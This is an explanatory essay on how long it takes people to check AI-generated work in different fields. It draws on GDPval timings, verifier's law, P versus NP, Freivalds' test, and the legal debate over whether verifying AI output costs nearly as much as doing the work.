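# How the cost of checking AI output differs between kinds of work

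## What checking AI output involves and how its cost is measured

Checking AI output means finding out whether an AI system's work, such as a program, a legal memo or a summary of a patient's record, is good enough to rely on. The system may need only minutes to produce the work, so a person's checking time can be most of its cost. That time varies widely. A computer runs a program's tests in seconds, but the blog post *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) points out that someone who really wants to verify a translation has to translate the paragraph again. Ease of checking may also affect what AI systems learn to do well, since according to "verifier's law" they improve fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check.

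Suppose a firm is letting sixty people go and owes each of them notice pay of one week's pay for every full year of service. A payroll manager asks an AI system for help working out the amounts. The system could write a program that reads the staff records and prints the sixty amounts, with a dozen tests attached, or a memo that sets out the rule, cites a statute, two court decisions and the staff contract, and lists the amounts.

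To check the program, the manager (or a colleague who reads code) first runs the tests. Each test gives the program an invented employee and compares the result with an expected amount, and within seconds all the tests pass. The passes are good evidence only if the expected amounts are correct. If the AI system wrote both the program and the tests and misread the rule, both contain the same mistake and every test still passes. Somebody therefore has to compare the tests with the specification (the statement of what the work is supposed to achieve), which here involves reading the contract. Then they have to work out which kinds of employee the tests leave out, such as part-timers or people who left and came back.

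The reader can't test the memo by running it, so they look up the statute and the two decisions and read enough around each relevant passage to see whether it supports the memo. They then search for exceptions the memo omits and decide whether a careful adviser would reach the same conclusion.

### Four kinds of check

These checks come in four kinds, and both answers need all of them. An existence check finds out whether a cited case, paper, record or data cell exists. For the program this takes almost no effort, because code that looks for a missing column in the staff records will usually crash. For the memo it takes a search or a click. *LLM's Verification Problem* counts web search among the tasks that take little effort to check for this reason, but a working link only shows that the page exists.

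A support check tests whether the cited page supports the claim in the output. This requires reading, and the time it takes depends on the source's length and how precisely the output cites it. A citation to a paragraph is much quicker to check than a citation to an entire ninety-page judgment.

In a completeness check, the checker looks for anything that should be in the output but was left out. This tends to take a lot of work, because nothing in the output shows what is missing. The checker has to either know already what should be there or go back through the whole source, which may be most of the original job. Finally, in a judgement check, the checker decides whether the choices of method, emphasis, argument or style were good. This takes someone competent in the field, and two competent people may well disagree.

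Any of these checks can go wrong in two ways. A false pass is wrong work that a check accepts, as when the notice-pay program's tests repeat the program's own misreading. A false alarm is correct work that a check rejects, as when a test expects "4500.00" and the program prints "4500". False alarms are not rare. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems from a well-known programming benchmark, in which engineers found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems. The auditors had picked problems that one model often failed, so the share for the whole benchmark could be lower. A report on any check should give both rates, since a checker who rejects everything will have no false passes but will also reject all the correct work.

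### Splitting a text into claims

A set of tests comes already divided into items that pass or fail. A memo doesn't, so the checker has to divide it into claims, where a claim is a single statement, taken out of a longer text, that a person can mark true or false by itself. Take this sentence: "Because Ms Okafor has nine full years of service and her contract adds nothing to the statutory rule, the firm owes her nine weeks' pay, as the appeal court confirmed last year." It contains at least five claims:

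- Ms Okafor has nine full years of service.
- Her contract adds nothing to the statutory rule.
- The firm owes her nine weeks' pay.
- The appeal court gave a decision on this subject last year.
- That decision confirms the entitlement.

A checker can test the first claim against the staff records and the second against the contract, but needs a law report for the last two. Splitting makes the work easier to share out, and it keeps a checker from accepting one half of a sentence because the other half is true. But the list drops the word "because", so a checker may miss a mistake in the reasoning. The list also omits any claim that the memo should have made but didn't, so splitting helps with support checks but does little for completeness.

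How the text is split also affects the error rate. If only the statement about the court's confirmation is false, the memo has one false claim in five, or 20%. A checker who counts whole sentences finds one false sentence out of one, or 100%. Error rates from two studies are comparable only if both split their texts in roughly the same way.

In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, Ma (2026) offers an explanation, for scientific papers, of why dividing up prose takes so long. Ma argues that an author has in mind something like a graph of claims, the evidence for each, assumptions and the links between them, and that writing flattens this graph into a reading order. Authors leave out assumptions because listing them would be tedious, and they may give a limitation its own paragraph without connecting it to the claim it qualifies. The checker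 has to find the central claims (which may appear in slightly different forms in the introduction and the conclusion), locate the evidence, recover the unstated assumptions and test whether the evidence supports the claims. With AI-written text, there may have been no graph to begin with. Ma is arguing a position and gives no timings, but the account fits the notice-pay memo well. Ma adds that every reader who wants to be sure has to repeat this work.

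### The checking ratio

The checking ratio can be used to compare kinds of work. It is the time a competent person needs to check a piece of work, divided by the time the same person would need to produce it. A ratio near 0 means that checking takes very little time relative to producing the work. At 1, checking takes as long as doing the work, so the person saves no time, and the ratio can also exceed 1.

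The best-known figures for this calculation come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from the real work of professionals with 14 years' experience on average. Its public part has 220 tasks, five from each of 44 occupations. Other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabelled AI and human deliverables. Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to assess a deliverable, a ratio of about 0.27. At median wages, the average costs were $361 and $86, a ratio of 0.24. The slightly lower ratio is weak evidence that checking was relatively quicker in the better-paid occupations.

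A ratio of 0.27 sounds comfortable, but it eats up most of the speed of the AI system. Patwardhan and colleagues modelled an expert who asks the system once, reviews the result and redoes the whole task if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the system's working time, R the review time, H the time to do the task by hand, and w the share of deliverables that graders rated better than the human one. Counting only M, GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the study, was about 90 times faster than the expert, taking about 4.5 minutes where the expert took 404. With R at 109 minutes and w at 39%, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which reduces the speed-up to 1.12. For the older GPT-4o, the speed-up was 0.87, so the expert would have finished sooner without it.

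Assuming a full redo may be too harsh, since many flawed drafts need only a small repair. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) therefore also considers the opposite extreme, in which repairs take no time. Even then, the gain cannot exceed 404/109, or about 3.7 times, as long as the expert reviews every deliverable. However good the AI system gets, the ceiling is one divided by the checking ratio. This ceiling assumes a single reviewer. If four people each check the deliverable for themselves, as Ma's argument suggests they might have to, they spend 436 minutes in total, more than one of them would have spent doing the task.

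### What the GDPval average hides

The ratio of 0.27 is an average over jobs as different as nursing, film editing and mechanical engineering. Patwardhan and colleagues break down their win rates by sector, occupation and file type, but they give review time only as a single mean. The time to do the tasks is also uncertain. Software logged the review times, but the 404 minutes (6.7 hours) come from experts' reports of their own work, which other experts validated. A separate table in the same paper gives a mean of 9.49 hours for the 220 tasks, which would lower the ratio to 0.19.

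Later timings suggest the opposite. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used recorded expert times for the same 220 tasks. Among tasks where the AI system matched or beat the unaided expert, the expert's average time ranged from 1.3 hours for legal work to 9 hours for production supervisors, and was under four hours in 11 of 13 occupational categories. AI systems do best on short tasks, so this selection biases the averages downwards. Still, if the true average were half of what GDPval's experts reported, the ratio would be 0.54.

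Zeinali and colleagues also logged the time each expert spent verifying their own deliverable, separately from the time spent making it. This is close to the missing breakdown, but checking one's own work differs from checking a stranger's, and their calculations use only the total time. In a software survey, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 respondents ranked eight review activities by the time they take, once for human-written and once for AI-written changes to a program. Writing feedback ranked 0.81 places lower for AI-written changes, and coordinating with other people ranked 0.38 places higher. The rankings don't show how many minutes each activity takes, so they can't be used to calculate a checking ratio either.

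A more serious problem is that the 109 minutes measured how long graders took to rank two or more deliverables, not how long it takes to find every error in one and repair it. The figure may be too high because graders had to learn an unfamiliar task from its files and read more than one answer, while a manager who set the task already knows what it is about. It may be too low because graders could stop once one deliverable was plainly worse, and they could use a human expert's answer as a partial key, which a real user wouldn't have. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so 0.27 can't be treated as a lower or upper bound.

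The GDPval tasks also came with few source files. *DAYJOB* (2026), a later benchmark of professional work, counts a median of one input file per GDPval task and none in 43% of them, against medians of 16.5 for its own healthcare tasks and 20.5 for its finance tasks. Checking for support and completeness takes longer when there are more sources, but so does the work itself, and whether the ratio of checking time to working time would rise or fall is an open question.

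Experts still often disagreed after almost two hours of assessment. When two experts independently judged the same output, their agreement score was 71%. The score between experts and an automated grader built on GPT-5 was 66%. Both scores include half credit for cases where only one side called a tie. Two graders choosing at random between "better" and "worse" would score 50%, so 71% is a modest result. When other experts re-examined deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost, they favored the AI version in 23% of their ratings. As Lijo notes, the time calculation treats review as perfect, although nobody measured how many errors the graders missed.

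### Cost of the check, error rate and harm

How hard an output is to check is separate from how often it is wrong and how serious a mistake would be, though people often say "hard to check" when they mean one of the other two. For example, a street address for a wedding invitation is quick to check and rarely wrong, but quite harmful if wrong.

In a thought experiment by Lijo, two analysts get the same AI draft of a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, a job that takes 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes. The second analyst does better if only time is measured, but has sent out two wrong figures for somebody else to find.

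How long should a sensible person check, then? Lijo models it as a search. Let q be the chance that the draft has a defect, κ the average number of minutes needed to find a defect that is there, R the minutes to repair it, and c the minutes of trouble it causes if it slips through. After V minutes of checking, the chance of having missed the defect is e^(−V/κ). It pays to continue until one more minute of checking saves only one minute of expected trouble:

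q × (c − R) × e^(−V/κ) / κ = 1

Rearranging gives q × e^(−V/κ) = κ/(c − R). The left side is the share of drafts that go out with an undetected defect. The right side does not contain q, so this share stays the same however many drafts are defective to begin with. With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, it is 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are defective, the person should check for about 12 minutes, and if 1% are, for less than one minute. A more accurate AI system therefore saves checking time here but does not make the finished work more accurate until its error rate drops below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worth the time.

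The other two quantities act differently. If defects take twice as long to find, then at a 10% error rate the person should check for about 18 minutes and will still let through 1.7%. If the harm falls from 600 minutes to 60, the same error rate no longer justifies any checking.

The model allows one defect per draft and assumes that the checker knows the error rate. The second assumption matters a good deal. Lijo gave an AI reviewer 40 drafts, 30% of them with a planted wrong figure. When the instructions stated the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave it as 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups out of a possible nine, and 22.5% of the drafts went out with a wrong figure. Only the stated error rate differed between the two conditions; the cost of each lookup was the same. The test used one AI model with its costs written into the instructions, so the result is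 weak evidence about people.

GDPval measures harm less than it measures anything else. Graders who rated the severity of GPT-5's losses most often chose "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a label for things like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GDPval's calculation of time and money saved leaves out what those mistakes would cost.

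## The view that checking is cheaper than doing

The most optimistic view of checking is that a person can usually recognise a good result in much less time than it takes to produce one. If so, AI systems can do the slow part of the work and leave people the quick part. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, calls a task asymmetric when a solution is much easier to check than to find. Sudoku is one example. Another is BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions. Finding an answer can mean browsing hundreds of websites, but someone who already has the answer can search for it and see whether it fits the question. Wei also says engineers need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while a layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. This example is weaker, because a visitor can see whether the photos load but not whether the site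 stores passwords safely.

Wei acknowledges that some tasks take as long to check as to do, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. The checking ratios in Wei's examples therefore run from almost 0 to far above 1, and essays and data processing, which people often ask AI systems for, don't have low ratios.

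### Preparing the check in advance

Wei argues that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. An answer key makes the answer to a competition mathematics problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests lets people check code without reading through it. For a request like "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players helps, but a checker still has to look up anyone who isn't on it.

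Preparation also takes time, so whether it saves time overall depends on how many outputs it serves. If preparation takes F minutes and each of N outputs then takes c minutes to check, the average time per output is F/N + c. Suppose a piece of work takes 240 minutes to produce and 60 to check by hand, and someone could spend 600 minutes writing tests that cut each check to 5. For a single output, the tests raise the checking time to 605 minutes and the ratio of checking time to production time from 0.25 to about 2.5. They save time overall from the eleventh output. Over 100 outputs, the average falls to 11 minutes, a ratio of about 0.05. A firm that needs one notice-pay memo a year has little reason to prepare an answer key for it.

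### Verifier's law

AI developers are at the other extreme, because they may check a huge number of attempts at the same tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, something scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that matter:

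- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

Wei predicts that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that has all five properties. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It works on problems like finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1, where a single good answer is valuable even if the method doesn't work on any other problem.

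As evidence for the law, Wei notes that almost all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he says a benchmark without those properties would be unlikely to become popular. This leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, so the record supports the claim that AI learns checkable tasks better than it supports the claim that AI fails to learn others. Wei says ease of training is "proportional" to verifiability, but he gives no unit for either, so the law can't be tested as an equation.

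### Why some checks are short

Finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes 23 divisions if you try the primes in order, since the first that works is 83, but checking the answer "83 times 97" takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. Cook writes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that when two 1,000-digit primes are multiplied, checking a proposed pair takes a split second but recovering the pair from the product is practically impossible, and that the security of the internet depends on this.

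Someone checking a filled sudoku makes sure that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once. They also compare the grid with the original clues, since a grid can obey all the rules and still be the solution to a different puzzle. The solver may have abandoned dozens of partial fillings, but the checker doesn't need to repeat any of them.

A check can also be short when the work involved no search. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers (matrices) takes n³ multiplications by the ordinary method. Freivalds' test checks the result without repeating that work. To check whether A × B = C, the checker picks a random list r of n zeros and ones and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. This requires three products of a table and a list, each taking n² multiplications.

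Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but an AI system's answer, C, has 13 as the last number. If r is (0, 1), then B × r is (0, 3) and A × (B × r) is (6, 12), but C × r is (6, 13), which reveals the error. If r is (1, 0), both sides equal (4, 10) and the check misses the error. Two of the four possible lists of 0s and 1s reveal it.

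A correct product always passes the test. A wrong product passes one round with a probability of at most 1/2, and k independent rounds with a probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion to recompute the product, and the chance of a false pass is below one in a million. Without this test, multiplying matrices would look like one of Wei's tasks that take as long to check as to do. Other tasks may look that way only because nobody has found a faster check yet.

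### Certificates

Some answers are hard to check by themselves but easy to check if the solver supplies something more. A certificate is extra output that makes a check short. Suppose a bakery has 40 tins and 60 eggs. A cake needs one tin and two eggs and earns £3, and a brioche needs one tin and one egg and earns £2. An AI system recommends making 20 of each, which earns £100. The plan clearly fits, since it uses 40 tins and 60 eggs, but is it the best one? The bakery could compare it with every other plan, or the system could supply one line of algebra. A plan with x cakes and y brioches uses x + y tins and 2x + y eggs, and adding the two limits gives

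(x + y) + (2x + y) = 3x + 2y ≤ 40 + 60 = 100

The profit is 3x + 2y, so no plan can earn more than £100. The baker can check this in a minute without knowing how the system found the plan. Cook notes that some larger optimization problems also produce certificates like this, so a phone might be able to verify a solution that took a powerful computer to find.

It is harder to certify that something doesn't exist than to confirm that it does, because, as Cook asks, how do you know whether you've looked hard enough? The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem* gives the example of a party guest whose host says the guest must know Rose, over by the dessert tray. The guest can confirm this with one glance. If the host said instead that the guest knew nobody there, the guest would have to check everyone in the room. Checking a memo for completeness is similar, because "The memo leaves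 out no relevant exception" is a claim that something doesn't exist. Even perfect citations for everything in the memo don't certify that claim.

### What P versus NP says about everyday work

People who hold this view often appeal to P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check within such a time. Every question in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists expect that some questions in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

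If they are right, there are questions for which checking a proposed solution is fast but no method of finding one is fast in every case. This wouldn't mean that checking is fast in general, since a question belongs to NP only if its "yes" answers have short certificates. A comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives the example of counting all the ways to make a logical formula true, a well-defined task that probably lacks such certificates. The comment contrasts this with choosing the best fridge for oneself, which isn't a well-defined problem, so the theory doesn't apply to it. The theory also describes how running times grow as inputs get longer, so it can't be used to work out how many minutes it takes to check a ten-page memo.

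### Christiano's claim about most fields

The claim that checking is easier than doing in most kinds of work therefore has to rest on experience. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes this claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky had seemed to him to argue that people couldn't verify important work by advanced AI systems, such as contributions to AI safety research. Christiano replies that this doesn't match practical experience in research and development, where "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

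In a later discussion, Christiano gave examples. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it. Verifying that general relativity explains known phenomena is easier than inventing the theory, and testing a quantum computer is easier than building one. He believes checking is also easier in philosophy, but admits that the evidence there is less objective.

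Christiano attaches conditions to some of his examples. He thinks software is easier to verify than to write if the checker can try it out and the author clearly explains what they did and why and also writes good tests. Verifying a machine-learning paper takes more data than the paper usually contains. In effect, he assumes that the work comes with something like a certificate, extra material that makes it easier to verify.

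Jan Leike, another AI safety researcher, makes the same general claim in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. His talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives the example of a programmer who is told which input triggers a bug and which line of code goes wrong. Confirming the bug is then much easier than finding it would have been. The tip is a certificate that the bug exists, but no similar tip can show that a program has no bugs.

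This is thin evidence for a claim about virtually every field. Christiano says he states his disagreements mostly without argument, and neither he nor Leike gives any timings. GDPval's rough average of 0.27 fits "easier" better than "much, much easier". Recognising an important idea is only one of the four kinds of check, and a paper with a good idea can still contain a false citation. Wentworth's best guess is that he and Christiano disagree about AI because Christiano believes checking is generally easy and Wentworth doesn't.

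### Karpathy's forecast of where AI improves fastest

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, uses the ease of checking to predict which tasks AI will automate. In *Verifiability* (2025), he argues that the best sign in the 1980s that computers would take over a task was that it could be specified as a simple procedure, as with bookkeeping. For AI, the best sign is that a computer can verify the result, because the AI system can then practise. To practise, the system must be able to start again and make many attempts, and an automatic process must be able to reward each one. Karpathy expects rapid progress in mathematics, code and anything that resembles a puzzle with a correct answer, and slower progress in creative and strategic work. His *2025 LLM Year in Review* describes how language models' abilities "spike" around subjects where this kind of training is possible.

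He has since added a second condition. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which covers a talk from April 2026, he attributes the uneven abilities of AI models to some combination of whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care". For example, GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5, and Karpathy thinks this was because OpenAI had added a lot of chess data. The second condition is plausible, but it makes the forecast harder to test, because if AI turns out to be bad at a task that is easy to check, one can always say that the labs didn't care about it. Karpathy also says that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, even writing, with a panel of AI judges. The forecast then depends on how good such judges are.

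Karpathy's remarks about code suggest that the law applies more to the parts of a task that the check measures than to the task as a whole. Code is among the subjects on which models are trained most heavily, yet he finds that the code they write, though it often works, is bloated, brittle and full of copied passages. He suspects that training includes no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one.

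### Does the user have the short check?

The checking ratio depends on what the checker has to work with as well as on the task, although the simplest version of this view considers only the task. The same competition problem has a ratio near 0 for someone with the answer key and a much higher one for someone without it. A developer can train a model on thousands of problems with known answers, but a user with a new problem has no key. An AI system can therefore become very good at a task through quick checks and still produce answers that its users find slow to check. The bakery has a similar problem if the system gives it the plan without the algebra.

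Even a perfect certificate only shows that the output meets the specification, which may be wrong. In *Automation and Validation*, Cook describes looking into collision-avoidance software while working for Amazon's drone program. Some of it came with a formal proof of correctness, but the proof assumed, for example, that two objects were flying at exactly constant speed and exactly the same altitude. Cook thinks proving the wrong thing is far more likely than an error in the program that checks the proof.

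Karpathy had a more ordinary case in an app he was building. Users signed in with a Google account and bought credits through the payment company Stripe, and his AI agent matched purchases to accounts by email address. Some people use different addresses for the two, so they might never have received the credits they paid for. A test would have missed this error if every invented customer used the same address for both.

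Getting the specification right takes effort that automatic checks may not remove. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models human effort as the sum of specifying the work, checking it, correcting it and dividing it into parts. Liang argues that automatic checks reduce the cost of checking and correcting but not of specifying, since someone who learns that an output is wrong still has to work out what the right one would be. Yet the formula behind one of Liang's simulations is more generous:

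human effort per decision = ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

Here ν is the share of decisions for which the AI system can't infer what the person wants, and v is how far a machine can check the result, from 0 to 1. With ν at 0.3, going from no automatic checking to complete automatic checking reduces the effort from 0.37 to 0.08. Most of this reduction comes from the factor 0.8, which represents the system correcting its own mistakes after failed checks. But a system can only correct itself against a specification somebody has already written. If the effort of writing the specification stays at 0.3, as Liang's argument implies, complete automatic checking reduces the total effort only to 0.32. All of these numbers are assumptions, so the size of the real reduction is unknown.

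## The view that checking costs nearly as much as doing when someone must answer for the result

A lawyer, doctor or auditor who signs something takes responsibility for it, whoever or whatever produced it. On the opposing view, they can only be sure that an AI system's work is sound by doing most of the work they would have done without it. The checking ratio is then close to 1, however quickly the system worked.

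### The verification-value paradox

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that checking AI output costs lawyers nearly as much as doing the work themselves. He reasons that AI models reproduce patterns in their training data with no built-in link to truth, that users can't see how a model reached its answer, and that lawyers have strict duties to be honest and not to mislead the court. He therefore writes in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) that lawyers must "exhaustively verify" anything an AI model produces.

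Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* quotes his definition of what AI is worth to a lawyer, which amounts to this:

net value = efficiency gain − verification cost

The gain includes savings in time, salaries and other resources. The cost comes from checking the output by hand for accuracy, completeness, relevance and so on. Yuvaraj claims that the two rise together, so the net value is often negligible. He doesn't expect automated checkers to help much, because they may have the same flaws. But he calls the paradox a hypothesis and accepts that AI can be useful in some contexts. *Caveat Lector* (2024) had already argued that using a language model to save resources is largely pointless if every response must be verified.

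Writing in Above the Law, the lawyer Stephen Embry imagines an AI system doing legal research that would otherwise take ten hours and producing 25 citations. He thinks confirming that each case exists and supports the point could take eight hours or more. Eight hours would be about 19 minutes per citation and a checking ratio of 0.8, but this is his guess rather than a measured time.

Yuvaraj argues that the cost of checking rises with the gain from using AI because the more people trust AI, the more its mistakes cost clients and the more important checking becomes. But a more important check isn't necessarily a much longer one. In Lijo's search model, with a 10% error rate, making an undetected error ten times as harmful raises the worthwhile checking time only from about 12 minutes to 24. Ramirez (2025), in *The paradox of the value of verification*, gives a better reason: more sophisticated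 tasks take longer to check. But they also take longer to do. If one task takes 10 hours to do and 4 to check, and another takes 100 and 40, using AI saves 6 hours on the first and 60 on the second.

### Which premises apply outside the law?

The premise about AI applies wherever people use the same kind of model, and the premise about duty applies beyond law. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) describe medicine, finance and law as fields where workers can delegate carrying out a task but not the responsibility for it. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), doctors still review AI-written records because patients' safety depends on them, and lawyers check AI-written briefs because courts punish those who don't.

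But these people answer for different things. An auditor gives an opinion that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, based partly on testing samples of transactions, so an auditor can be fully accountable without having checked every entry. Researchers put their names to every sentence of a paper, but an honest mistake usually leads to a correction rather than a fine. The duty to check everything is strongest where a single false statement can do serious harm, as in a court filing or a list of a patient's allergies.

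Even lawyers don't always have to check everything equally. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, examines the rules that apply in New York, including an American Bar Association opinion. Under that opinion, the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may check less if earlier tests of the tool give a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Williams objects that hardly any such evidence exists for legal AI. A lawyer who can't test the tool must then verify everything or accept a significant risk, so Yuvaraj's strict version may be close to right in practice.

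### Two cost curves

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer an economic version that covers all kinds of work. They compare the cost of having a machine do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result:

cost to automate = H / (K × (A + P))

cost to verify = w × t / S

In the first equation, H is the complexity of the task, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is a firm's private knowledge. In the second, t is the time until it becomes clear whether the work was right, S is the checker's experience and w is the wage for that experience. If computing power doubles, the cost to automate halves and the cost to verify stays the same.

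Slow feedback raises the cost to verify. A programmer learns of a compiler error within milliseconds, but an investor in a new company may wait years to learn whether the investment was a mistake. Catalini and colleagues include this wait in the cost to verify because the person who approved the work remains liable throughout. Their cost to verify can therefore be high even if the checking takes an hour, so it differs from the checking time used in the checking ratio.

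Experts check work faster because they can often foresee how something will turn out, but they are scarce and expensive. If a checker with twice the experience takes half the time but earns three times the wage, verification costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues call this "verification cost disease".

In their model, handing a task to AI is safe only if the AI costs less than a person and the task is valuable enough to justify the cost of checking. If the AI costs less but checking isn't worth the cost, firms have an incentive to use the output unchecked. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that whoever receives the output, such as a judge, client or colleague, then often has to check and correct it.

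The equations state assumptions about how the two costs behave, not measurements of them, and there is no obvious unit for the complexity of a notice-pay memo or the experience of its reader. The second equation also leaves out better checking tools, although Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in them to lower the cost of checking. The forecast that the curves will move apart depends partly on that omission.

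### Ruling out every mistake

John Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues against the optimistic view using an example from computer science, the field that view draws on. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so he picks a task outside it, writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Anyone can write such a program, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it halts.

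Someone writing secure software needs only one program that works, so they can stick to techniques they understand. But a checker who has to certify a stranger's software needs a method that works on any program they receive, and must rule out every kind of weakness, including kinds they have never thought of.

A reply below the post points out that a checker can refuse hard cases. If a program is too obscure to judge, the checker can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. A law firm can likewise reject any AI memo that doesn't cite exact paragraphs. A response to this was that an adversary could produce work that looks obviously fine and isn't. That is a serious worry for software security, but less so for a memo with an accidental mistake.

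One participant in the discussion argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Someone replied that if including an error meant death, nobody would be competent to write papers either. High stakes slow down the original work as well as the checking, so they don't necessarily bring the checking ratio closer to 1.

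Wentworth's argument matters most for completeness checks. In an existence check on 25 citations, the checker also has to confirm every one, but the list is short enough to go through.

### Reading the sources or redoing the search

The paradox depends heavily on whether the lawyer must also check for missing cases. Suppose Embry's ten hours consist of four hours of searching and discarding cases, four hours of reading the 25 that end up in the memo, and two hours of writing. Checking that the 25 cases support the memo means repeating the four hours of reading, a ratio of 0.4. A careful lawyer would have read those cases anyway, and the AI system still saves up to six hours. If the lawyer also has to repeat the search to see what is missing, the ratio rises to 0.8 and the saving falls to two hours, less any time spent on editing.

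Williams's view that redoing the work is the only way to find an omission seems too strong. In one of Williams's examples, a New York judge complains that AI-written filings ignore controlling decisions by the state's appeal courts. A judge who knows those decisions can notice that they are missing without redoing the research. Experience can replace some of the search, as Catalini and colleagues assume. Williams is closer to the truth for a lawyer in an unfamiliar field or someone without a lawyer. But even redoing all the research by hand wouldn't give certainty, because a lawyer can still miss a case.

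Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique of Yuvaraj's paper, objects that he has no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify than cases found in other ways. A reader replied that they obviously do, since a lawyer can spend a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist. Invented cases do add work that textbooks and ordinary case databases don't, but neither side gives figures for how much time they add.

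### Would checking a sample be enough?

Lawyers already accept checking only a sample in some work. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) reports that when lawyers search a large collection of documents for evidence, they check the AI system's decisions on stratified samples, drawing some documents from each category. If 300 documents drawn at random from 10,000 contain no mistakes, the lawyer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Up to 100 documents may still be wrong, but that may be acceptable if the duty is to keep the error rate low.

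Williams argues that spot-checking doesn't work for a generated document, which is a single piece of writing and not a sample of anything. If one of 25 citations is false, checking five at random gives a 20% chance of finding it, and at least a 95% chance requires checking 24. Spot-checking therefore can't satisfy a duty to make sure no citation is false.

Checking a sample works better when mistakes have a common cause. If the notice-pay program gets the rule wrong for all part-timers, checking one part-timer's amount will reveal the error. A firm that fully checks a sample of its AI memos learns how often the system makes mistakes on that kind of memo, which could justify checking later ones less. That justification weakens when the system or the task changes.

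### Does the view need errors to be rare, hidden and costly?

This view depends on errors being both hard to spot and serious. A wrong address on a wedding invitation is serious but easy to spot. A clumsy sentence in an internal note may take a while to find, but it does little harm if missed.

When AI errors are rare, a worker's best choice can be not to check, even though the employer would still want checking. Huang and colleagues model a worker who chooses how much effort, from 0 to 1, to put into checking AI output. The benefit of checking depends on the chance that the output is wrong, the chance of finding the error and the value of correcting it. With the values from their illustration, and with the worker's speed set to 0.5 and checking ability to 1, the worker's best choice is an effort of 0.68 if the AI system is wrong 35% of the time. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the best choice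 is not to check. The employer, who has more to lose and bears less of the burden of the effort, would still want an effort of 0.75 at the 5% error rate.

These inputs are invented, but they show why it matters who answers for the result. When errors are rare, a worker has reason to stop checking unless they bear enough of the loss. A lawyer under a strict duty doesn't have that choice and must do a full check even when most checks find nothing. The view can also hold when errors are common, and then the lawyer must fix them too.

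### How professionals rely on juniors

Senior professionals have long signed work by juniors without redoing it. According to the critique in Slaw, lawyers already verify junior memos and expert reports, so AI only changes where the checking happens. If answering for work meant redoing it, a law firm partner would gain nothing from having juniors.

Whether an AI system saves money also depends on what the work and its review cost without it. Suppose a junior spends ten hours on a memo at £60 an hour and a partner reviews it for one hour at £300, for a total of £900. If an AI system writes the memo instead, the firm saves money only if the partner can check it in less than three hours (ignoring the price of the system). Even then, a check that takes more than an hour uses more of the partner's time than before, and that time is the firm's scarcest resource.

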